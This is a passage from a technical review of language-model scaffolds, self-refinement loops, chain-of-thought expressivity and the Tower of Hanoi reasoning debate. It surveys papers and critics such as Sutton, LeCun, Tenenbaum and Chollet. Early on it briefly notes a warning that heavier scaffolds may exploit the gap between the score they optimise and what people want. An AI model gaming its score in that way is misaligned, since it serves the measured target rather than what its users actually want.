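The earlier formula for a round of criticism makes the difference concrete. With the same invented rates for the critic and the reviser, a drafter that starts at 40% accuracy climbs to 53%, 62% and 68% over three rounds. Anyone who stopped measuring there would report steady progress. But if the rates stay the same, accuracy approaches 83% and never passes it, because at that point each round spoils as many right answers as it repairs wrong ones. In the earlier notation the ceiling is

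p* = dr / (dr + fs)

The ceiling doesn't depend on the drafter's own accuracy, so training a new model on the loop's answers raises it only if the new model is also a better critic or reviser. A model that is only a better drafter starts near 83%, and further reflection adds almost nothing.

More computation can make performance worse. AISafety.info warns that heavier scaffolds may exploit the gap between the score they optimise and what people want. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar effect with very large numbers of candidate answers.

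### Who supplies the intelligence?

The same 2023 argument includes a thought experiment meant to show that a scaffold can do more than bring out a fixed amount of latent ability in the model, and that the model therefore puts no natural ceiling on what the whole system can do. A scaffold is ordinary code, so it could contain any program from classical AI, the tradition of hand-written rules and symbolic search, though building one that way would be wildly impractical.

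A language model in a scaffold can run any classical program. But a scaffold that contained a complete chess engine and called the model only to compare two numbers would beat any grandmaster, and it would play equally well with a pocket calculator in place of the model. The intelligence would come from the people who wrote the engine. Chollet's measure would count the engine among the system's priors and give the system little credit for its chess. Also, nobody has written a generally intelligent classical program, so being able to run any classical program doesn't give the system general intelligence.

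A scaffold is better evidence for the proposal if it is short and general relative to the range of tasks it handles, or if the model writes it. A model that writes scaffolds could in principle improve the scaffold that makes it more capable, then use the result to find further improvements. Whether that snowballs depends on how much each improvement helps to find the next, and the guess in the thought experiment was that it would fall a little short. GEPA already has a model rewrite a pipeline's prompts, but people still choose the pipeline and the score. According to AISafety.info, a simple scaffold captures most of the value for most applications. Its account also notes that some people expected scaffolding to lead quickly to general intelligence, but that this had "not yet been the case".

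### Missing and unreliable steps

If a model can't perform some step at all, no arrangement of calls that depends on that step will work. Some tasks that seem beyond a model, such as dividing a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one, become possible once it can write down intermediate steps. Others might remain impossible because the network's design doesn't support the kind of thinking they need, or because training never taught it. Good research, for instance, may require looking at a problem until a mental picture forms, and only then putting it into words.

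Advocates reply that the same work might be done entirely in words, and that this could be worthwhile even if it were a hundred times slower. A scaffold can also pass some steps to a tool, such as a physics simulator, which answers the objection where a suitable tool exists. But the first reply assumes factored cognition, which is what is in dispute.

Reliability is easier to quantify. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the task, a chain of 69 steps fails about half the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% extends that to about 6,900 steps. A small change in the error rate per step can therefore turn a useless agent into one that can work for days, and some people explained the disappointing agents of 2023 and early 2024 this way. The proposed remedy is to add checks that catch errors. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the program then redoes those steps correctly, the error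 rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chain can run for about 690 steps before its chance of failure reaches half. This works only if the check catches the errors the model actually makes.

By 2024 one of the proposal's main advocates acknowledged that useful agents had been slower to appear than he expected. He still thought scaffolded models might be the fastest route to general intelligence, perhaps with a successor to GPT-4, but he now worried that developers would train planning and reasoning into the models by reinforcement learning before scaffolds became good enough. Part of the proposal's appeal had been that a scaffold keeps its goals and plans in readable text. Developers of reasoning models did train much of the checking and planning into the network.

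### Hand-built structure

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a reason to have expected this. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems built around human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method with far more computation does better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Something similar happened in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

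Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think", and a scaffold with a planner, a critic and an executive looks like a clear case of this. He also names learning and search as two methods that seem to scale without limit, and many loops are a form of search. A program that samples a thousand drafts and keeps the one that passes a test contains very little human insight and can use a thousand times more computation. The lesson therefore counts against elaborate hand-written roles and in favour of plain generate-and-test loops with good verifiers. Advocates of readable scaffolds can also reply that a program can search over scaffolds, with a model proposing candidates in plain language. Sutton's evidence is historical, and it can't establish how long a hand-built scaffold stays useful before a better model makes it unnecessary.

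### Predicting what will happen

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects this route to general intelligence. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview about his company AMI Labs, he argues that an intelligent system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models can't. He sees reasoning as a search through an internal model of the world. In his view, language models just produce one token after another, and chain of thought is "a very, very inefficient way" of pushing them towards reasoning.

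LeCun also calculates that a four-year-old, awake for about 16,000 hours, has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the two optic nerves, which together carry about 2 million bytes per second. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. He concludes that training on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence. But the number of bytes doesn't measure how much a child learns from them, since one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next. People blind from birth also become fully intelligent without any of this visual data.

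The point about search applies more strongly to a single call than to a loop. If a scaffold generates many candidates, scores them and develops the best ones, the whole system is searching even if the model isn't. But the system may have no way to foresee results. In programming it can run the code instead, but an agent that controls a chemical plant can't learn by trying every valve. LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is the substance of the reasoning. Those fields also have the best automatic verifiers, so his view and the view that loops stop working without verifiers lead to similar predictions there.

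LeCun hasn't softened his position. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April 2026 that almost no current agents could predict the outcome of their actions. He predicted that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. In Paris that September, he again said language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). LeCun has a stake in this, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models, systems that predict how a situation will change after an action.

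In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, also wants explicit models of the world, but he gives language models a large role in building them. He notes that current systems perform unevenly. GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard contest for American high-school students, but under 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. He proposes using a language model to translate a situation into a probabilistic program, then using Bayesian inference in that program to do the reasoning.

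His group's prototype, called a model synthesis architecture, answers questions about team sports. Suppose Val and Gale lose a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and the question is how strong Sam is. The language model first turns the result and the question into fragments of code. It then writes down background knowledge in ordinary language, such as that strength varies between athletes and that stronger ones may try harder. It turns these notes into a small program with probabilities attached, and an inference algorithm computes the answer. If someone adds that Kay barely slept, the system extends the program to include tiredness. The prototype's judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

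This is itself a language model cascade by Dohan's definition, in which the program reweights the samples at each stage by probability. Tenenbaum disagrees with the 2023 proposal about which part should do the reasoning. His evidence is early, as he says, and it measures agreement with human judgements rather than correctness. He also admits that cognitive scientists wrote at least some of the code in the domains where such models predict people best. The model synthesis architecture is meant to remove that dependence. Until it does so across many domains, his approach shares a problem with the scaffold that contains a chess engine. Sutton would also object, since he specifically warns against building in simple ideas of space, objects and other agents. Tenenbaum answers that the system can assemble small, temporary models as needed, so nobody has to write one giant model of the world.

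### Unfamiliar problems

Chollet argues that success on known tasks may only reflect good preparation. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his puzzle benchmarks, still uses his 2019 definition of intelligence in *ARC-AGI Series*. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) claimed that large-scale pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". This criticism of making models bigger does not rule out systems that adapt while solving a problem. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he sees the field moving towards systems that work out their own solutions to new problems, much as a programmer does. The Decoder also reports that his laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build a system that adds reusable abstractions to a library as it solves more problems.

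A loop that writes a program for an unfamiliar puzzle, tests it on the examples and revises it is fairly close to what Chollet wants, though he would still ask how much computation and preparation it took. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Chollet accepts that passing ARC-AGI-1, his first set of puzzles, shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", but adds that it reveals rather little about how intelligent a system is. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the later ARC-AGI-3, made a similar point while that benchmark was still unsolved, telling Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating it would not mean general intelligence had arrived. On this view, passing the tests is only weak evidence for general intelligence, although failing them is strong evidence against it.

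### What each view predicts

Few of these writers made forecasts about draft-and-refine loops, but their positions imply different results. If the 2023 proposal is right, one short, general scaffold should help a model with many unrelated tasks and beat the same number of independent drafts. Further rounds should keep helping, and stronger models should achieve more with simpler scaffolds. If Sutton's lesson applies, hand-written roles should become less useful with each generation of models, while loops built on search should keep improving with more computation.

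If LeCun is right, loops will do well in mathematics and code but badly at everyday planning, especially when an agent can't test an action before taking it. If Chollet is right, a loop tuned for one kind of problem will gain little on a new kind unless it can build a new solution from a few examples. Tenenbaum would expect a model that writes an explicit program of the situation to handle surprises better than one that reasons only in words. He also expects that by about 2028 researchers will need a day or less to program Bayesian models that used to take weeks.

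Nearly everyone in this debate could accept that a loop succeeds with a proof checker or a test suite, so such a success would do little to resolve their disagreement. A model that reliably improved its own answers without outside information would be more informative, as would a loop that made real progress on research that no automatic score can judge.

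## The Tower of Hanoi: what repeated calls can compute

The case for composed language models depends on long chains of calls. Theorists have good reason to think that a model that writes down intermediate results can solve problems that no single forward pass can. But researchers have argued since 2025 about whether real models can follow a long chain without making mistakes, using the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, as a test case.

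### The limited depth of one pass

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. To say where the ball ends up, a person watching only has to remember which cup it is under after each swap. A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, takes in the whole list of swaps at once and passes it through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but it can use only the results of the layers below it. A calculation in which every step depends on the one before must therefore fit within that fixed number of layers.

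The network could shorten such a calculation by working in parallel. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, so that 1,000 swaps would take about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and the network's number of layers is fixed. Roughly speaking, TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, and NC¹ is the class that simple circuits can solve in a logarithmic number of rounds. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

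In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved under that assumption that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length. They proved the same for solving systems of linear equations. Both problems take quite modest amounts of work in total, but too much of it has to happen in sequence for a fixed number of layers.

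Intermediate tokens remove this obstacle. A model can turn (2 + 4) × 3 − 5 into 6 × 3 − 5, then 18 − 5, then 13, doing one operation each time and copying the rest. Feng and colleagues showed that five layers are enough for this, with a width that doesn't depend on the length of the expression. Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer, so the "effective depth" grows with the number of tokens it writes.

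How much the working helps depends on how long it is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, matched different amounts of it to standard classes of problems:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and nothing beyond what a computer with a tiny (logarithmic) memory can solve |
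| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In their proof, the transformer carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for each token it writes. They also proved an upper bound on the gain. A Turing machine can reproduce a chain of t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, so a chain of thought adds only computing steps. According to the summary in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit.

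### A universal computer made of prompts

These proofs design a network's weights for the purpose. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) instead uses an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. A model that reads at most 4,096 tokens can receive only finitely many inputs, so on its own it is no more powerful than a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans gives the model an external dictionary, which stores named pieces of text and in theory has no size limit.

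The combined system imitates U₁₅,₂, a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols that can run any program if someone writes the right starting data on its tape. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The scaffold fetches the prompt for the machine's current state and inserts the symbol, 0 or 1, at the current position on the tape.
2. The model writes out which symbol to put there, which way to move and which state comes next.
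3. The scaffold stores these values in the dictionary and starts again, unless the next state is "halt".

In state A, for example, the prompt gives a default result (write 0, move right, go to state B) and an exception if the symbol is 1 (write 1, move right, stay in A). The scaffold only matches text patterns and adds or subtracts one, which rules out outside code as the source of the universal computation. Fifteen states with two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so the system needs only 29 prompts. Schuurmans ran all of them at temperature zero and the model got every one right, which completes the proof.

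The comparison between a scaffolded model and a computer has been proved for this one model. But the model only has to evaluate one "if" at a time, while the dictionary and a human-written program do the rest. Some of the other models Schuurmans tried failed even at this, and he couldn't get reliable answers to prompts that used "if-then-else" instead of "if-then".

### From "can" to "will"

The theorems establish that suitable weights exist for somewhat idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and a slightly altered way of rescaling numbers between layers. Training may never find such weights. Feng and colleagues tested whether it could by training transformers on four kinds of problem. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models that wrote out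 the steps learned to produce whole solutions, even for inputs longer than those in training. However, these models were trained on many demonstrations of the correct procedure, whereas a general-purpose model facing an unfamiliar problem also has to find the procedure.

The theorems also do not predict where a particular model will fail, because they concern inputs that grow without limit. A network with dozens of layers may have more than enough depth for ten rounds of combining swaps.

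Reliability is a bigger gap. The proofs assume that every step is exact, and Schuurmans's argument depends on the same prompt always producing the same output. Real models can fail to do this even at temperature zero, and one wrong symbol on the tape can make every later step wrong.

### Where reasoning models collapsed

The Tower of Hanoi is a good test of reliability because adding discs makes the solution longer without requiring any new ideas. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that tests language models on games, gives the usual recursive solution: move all but the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest to the third peg, then move the others onto it. If T(n) is the number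 of moves for n discs, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, and since one disc takes one move, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested the reasoning models of early 2025 on this puzzle and three others, which involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks. They wanted puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces without changing the rules. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, compared DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3, and also ran OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

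On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token allowance left.

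Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The collapse still came at about the same size, and the same thing happened with the checkers puzzle. This is their most interesting result for anyone building a cascade, because it suggests a good plan isn't enough. They concluded that the models lacked generalisable problem-solving ability.

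### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available. Lawsen also quoted a model that, in someone else's replication, cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for solid statistics, and that the models in the original experiments had collapsed well before they reached the token limit.

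His other objection is hard to dispute. In the river puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the crossing is impossible. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted every one as a failure.

They removed these cases in a revised version of the paper, along with towers of more than 12 discs, but defended their conclusions. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, far from any limit on length. A model that stopped early to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list. Random sampling wasn't the main cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles with sampling and none at temperature zero. On the river puzzle, they noted that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only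 11 moves.

On programs, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the puzzle's solution is so well known that a model could reproduce the code from its training data. They compared relying on code to a student using software in an exam on integration. Their objection is fair if the question is what the model can reason through in words. But in a cascade, the model can write the program and the scaffold can run it, so the collapse is poor evidence about what the whole system can do.

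In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time from the current position, so the output limit no longer mattered. The model still struggled at around eight discs. Adding another role to a scaffold does not necessarily make it more capable, since two copies of the model taking turns did worse than one, struggling from four discs onwards. The copies rarely broke the rules, but they tended to move discs back and forth endlessly.

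Gemini did much better on the solvable river puzzles. It succeeded reliably with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, a setup Shojaee and colleagues had used. The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one pair can ferry the other 99 across in turn, which takes 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The river results in *The Illusion of Thinking* were therefore due partly to impossible puzzles and partly to the choice of models. Its finding that models fail on the Tower of Hanoi held up better.

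### How errors compound

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of making 1,000 moves without a mistake. Its chance of solving the 20-disc tower is practically zero. Some of the collapse is therefore to be expected from any slightly unreliable process, whether or not the model understands the puzzle.

A fixed error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. If errors on eight discs typically appear around move 40, the rate is roughly 2.5% per move, and a model with that rate would solve the 31-move puzzle with five discs only about 46% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five discs. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten discs, yet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. The error rate seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, even though each move is equally simple, probably because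 the model has to keep track of the discs in a longer and longer text.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) dealt with both problems by giving every move its own model calls. Its system, MAKER, solved the 20-disc tower in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

Each call receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure, but not the rest of the history. If the previous move was of the smallest disc, the procedure is to make the only legal move that leaves that disc alone; otherwise, it is to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise. The call returns its move and the resulting position, which the scaffold puts into the next prompt. With this setup, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the team added discs, which supports the idea that the long text caused much of the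 earlier trouble.

To deal with the remaining errors, MAKER calls the model several times for each move and counts the answers as votes. It accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes. This differs from self-consistency, which votes once on complete answers.

The chance of accepting a wrong answer is easy to work out if there are only two candidates. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have had w + k right ones, and that particular sequence of votes has probability

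p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k)

The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, so the right answer is that many times as likely to win overall. One of the two eventually wins, which gives

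chance of a wrong decision = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 99, and each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer:

| Lead k | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected wrong decisions in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a flawless run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically 0 |
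| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A task with 99 times as many moves needs only one more vote of lead, which adds only about one call per move. The total number of calls therefore grows roughly as s log s for a task of s moves.

This only works if the steps are small. If one call had to make 500 moves at 99% accuracy each, it would get them all right less than 1% of the time, so the scaffold would need a huge number of calls before enough of them agreed. Meyerson and colleagues show that the number of calls needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

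The researchers estimated error rates and costs on a sample of moves before the full run. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, had by far the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. Its error rate was around 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with k = 3. The run needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total.

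### When votes share a mistake

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only about one of the million moves, but this happened far more often when the scaffold accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

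MAKER discards long or malformed answers and asks again. Once an answer passed about 700 tokens, its chance of being wrong rose to around 10%. One of these long answers treated disc 2 as free to move when disc 1 was on top of it. That seemed to leave three legal moves where the procedure should have left only one, and the model repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it eliminated many cases in which several votes failed together.

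It didn't get rid of all of them. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, because the model often mistook the bottom disc on one peg for the top one and tried to put disc 13 on a peg where disc 2 was on top. The paper's sample answers include two versions of this mistake that make the same illegal move but record different positions afterwards, so the scaffold counted them as rival candidates. That split the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to win.

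As in the baker's problem, voting makes an error more likely if a single wrong answer is more likely than the right one. One such move among a million would probably ruin the run, and the average error rate would not reveal it. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make shared errors less likely.

In this puzzle, a few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move without any vote. Voting is more useful for tasks where no such check exists, but those are also the tasks where it is hardest to know whether the errors are independent.

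### Who finds the steps?

MAKER shows that a cascade can carry out a very long plan. It is much weaker evidence that a cascade can make one, because the researchers decided what counted as a step, what each call should see and which procedure to follow. They separate "insight" from "execution" and claim only to have shown execution, adding that models usually suggest the same procedure when nobody supplies one. Giving a model the procedure hadn't helped in the Apple experiments, where it had to write the whole solution in one go. Splitting the task into short stretches wasn't enough for Gemini, which apparently had to find its own procedure. MAKER supplied the procedure, split the task and added voting, so its success doesn't show how much each part contributed.

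The same model that writes a correct program for 15 discs could have written one here and saved three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and argue that the puzzle is a stand-in for long tasks with no short program. The open question for them is whether important tasks of that kind break down into steps small enough for a model to get right most of the time, and whether anyone can find those steps at a reasonable cost. This is the question behind factored cognition, with the added requirement that answers to each step be comparable enough to vote on.

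In a preliminary experiment, gpt-4.1-mini had to find the steps itself. One call splits a multiplication into two simpler problems and describes how to combine the results, and other calls vote on the proposed split. The program repeats this for each part down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, outperforming a single call on both. Multiplication is an easy test of this method, because schoolbooks explain how to break it up.

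*Recursive Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to long documents. As *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes it, the document stays outside the model's context window. The model examines it with code, reads pieces of it, starts new calls for sub-questions, and adds their answers to what it has collected. On OOLONG, a test of using information scattered through long texts, the system still performed strongly at one million tokens, where models reading everything in a single pass did much worse. The model chooses its own sub-questions, so this is better evidence of decomposition than MAKER. But it is mostly evidence about reading. Unlike a wrong move in the puzzle, a mistake in one passage of a document need not spoil the next.

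*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a more formal version in which the scaffold keeps a stack of "frames", one for each unfinished subproblem. The model is given only the top frame. When it finds an answer, the scaffold discards that frame's working and passes only the answer to the frame below. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi suits this design. Twenty discs would need only about 20 short frames at a time, which would solve the problem of the ever-longer text. But the system would still have to make over a million moves, and if a frame returned a wrong answer, the working that might have exposed the error would already be gone.

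## Self-Refine and its critics: a model revising its own drafts

A few lines of code can reject an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi, but most of what people ask language models to write has no such check. The easiest substitute is to have the model criticise its own draft and then revise it. Self-Refine, a method published in 2023, does this, and researchers have argued ever since about whether repeated self-revision improves a model's reasoning or only its style.

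### How Self-Refine works

Self-Refine runs one model under three prompts, each with a few worked examples:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The model comments on the draft. The worked examples show comments that name a specific fault and suggest a remedy.
3. The model rewrites the draft in light of the comments.

The program repeats the last two steps up to four times, stopping early if the comments indicate that the draft is good enough. It keeps earlier drafts and comments in the prompt so the model can avoid repeating mistakes. This is intrinsic self-correction, because no information comes from outside the model.

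In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model first replies only that it's a good way to socialise and stay active. The model then comments that this reply gives no information about the game and ignores what the user might want. The revised reply mentions reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before.

Self-Refine's developers tested it on seven tasks. The gains were large on dialogue and style. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. On mathematical word problems, GPT-4 had little room to improve and only went from 92.9% to 93.1%, but GPT-3.5 had plenty and stayed at 64.1%. The critique step was the weak point, as ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of its own solutions to these problems.

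A critic will help improve a dull reply if it suggests any of the many ways to make it more engaging. But correcting a wrong sum requires fixing a particular mistake, and a reviser that hasn't located the mistake may well leave it in or introduce another.

### One call against seven

Some of Self-Refine's gains may have come from its prompts. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a task in which the model writes a coherent passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. In the original experiment, the loop raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%, using seven calls. However, the original prompt for the draft didn't make it clear that the model had to use every concept, whereas the feedback prompt had it look for missing ones.

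Self-Refine's first prompt did not tell the model to include all the concepts in its paragraph. The model received that instruction only during the refinement loop, although it should have had it from the start. When Huang and colleagues added the instruction to the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8% of the concepts. Running the Self-Refine loop on these better drafts reduced coverage to 75.1%.

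### Unaided revision in 2023

The main experiments in the same paper tested reasoning. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again. Each round of correction took two more calls, so two rounds took five in total. The questions were word problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

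| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With oracle stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Unaided revision lowered the score in every row of the table. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, yogurts cost $5 for four, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $2.50 a day, but on review it wrote that it had made a mistake.

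The wording of the review prompt may have encouraged this, because instructing GPT-3.5 to review its answer and "find problems" implies that there are some. In CommonsenseQA, several of the wrong options usually look relevant, so a model that has identified a supposed problem with its answer can easily switch to another.

Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wordings on two other models. Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, still fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5% on GSM8K after two rounds of revision. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, gained nothing from the extra calls for unaided revision but lost little. With its best prompt, it went from 91.5% to 91% on GSM8K and from 84% to 83.5% on CommonsenseQA. Each test used 200 questions, so each drop was a single question.

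They argue that a well-designed first prompt already gets about the best answer the model can give. Asking the model to review that answer adds no information about the problem, and the extra text may steer the model away from it. All of these models date from 2023, before developers began training models to check their work while they reason.

### Why oracle stopping inflates results

The last column of the table shows gains everywhere, although the models and correction prompts were the same. Only the stopping rule differed. The program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the model was right, so the loop could correct wrong answers but could not make right ones wrong.

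Random guessing can produce most of this benefit. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 chose the right one 75.8% of the time. Suppose a program replaces each wrong answer with a random pick from the other four options, then picks from the remaining three if that is also wrong. It will find the right answer in half of these cases, which brings the total to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 with two rounds of criticism and revision reached 89.7%.

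Reflexion, another method from 2023, has a model write a note about what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the program includes that note in the prompt for the next attempt. According to Huang and colleagues, the reasoning gains reported for Reflexion and a similar method, RCI, came from using the correct answers to guide the loop, and vanished without them. For coding tasks, a test suite can legitimately provide the same signal, but word problems don't come with one.

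### Debate against voting

Even when a loop improves accuracy, the same number of independent drafts and a vote might have done better. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K:

| Responses used | Debate | Vote among independent answers |
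| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate helped, but it was a poor use of nine responses. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate helped because the copies converged on a common answer, as in a vote, and not because of the criticism.

They didn't run this comparison for a single model revising its own answer, but judging by the numbers above, revision would probably have done worse than voting. Five calls of unaided revision left GPT-3.5's score slightly lower than it started, while voting among three answers raised a slightly earlier version's score by almost six points.

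### Where repeated revision ends up

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tried to predict the effect of many rounds from the results of one. They use two rates. CL, for confidence level, is the chance that a right answer is still right after a round. CS, for critique score, is the chance that a round turns a wrong answer into a right one. If Aₜ is accuracy after t rounds, the right answers consist of those that survived and those that the round repaired:

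Aₜ = CL × Aₜ₋₁ + CS × (1 − Aₜ₋₁)

This is the earlier formula for a round of criticism with fewer symbols. CL corresponds to 1 − fs, and CS to dr. Setting Aₜ and Aₜ₋₁ both equal to A* gives the earlier ceiling, the accuracy at which repeated rounds level off:

A* = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting A* from both sides of the recurrence shows how quickly accuracy gets there:

Aₜ − A* = (CL − CS) × (Aₜ₋₁ − A*)

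Each round multiplies the distance between the model's accuracy and its limit by CL − CS. With CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.20, the limit is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%, and each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance. A model that starts at 60% keeps 95% of its right answers (57 points) and corrects 20% of its wrong ones (8 points), which brings it to 65% after one round and 68.75% after two. A model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then to about 85.6%, and with more rounds both models approach 80%.

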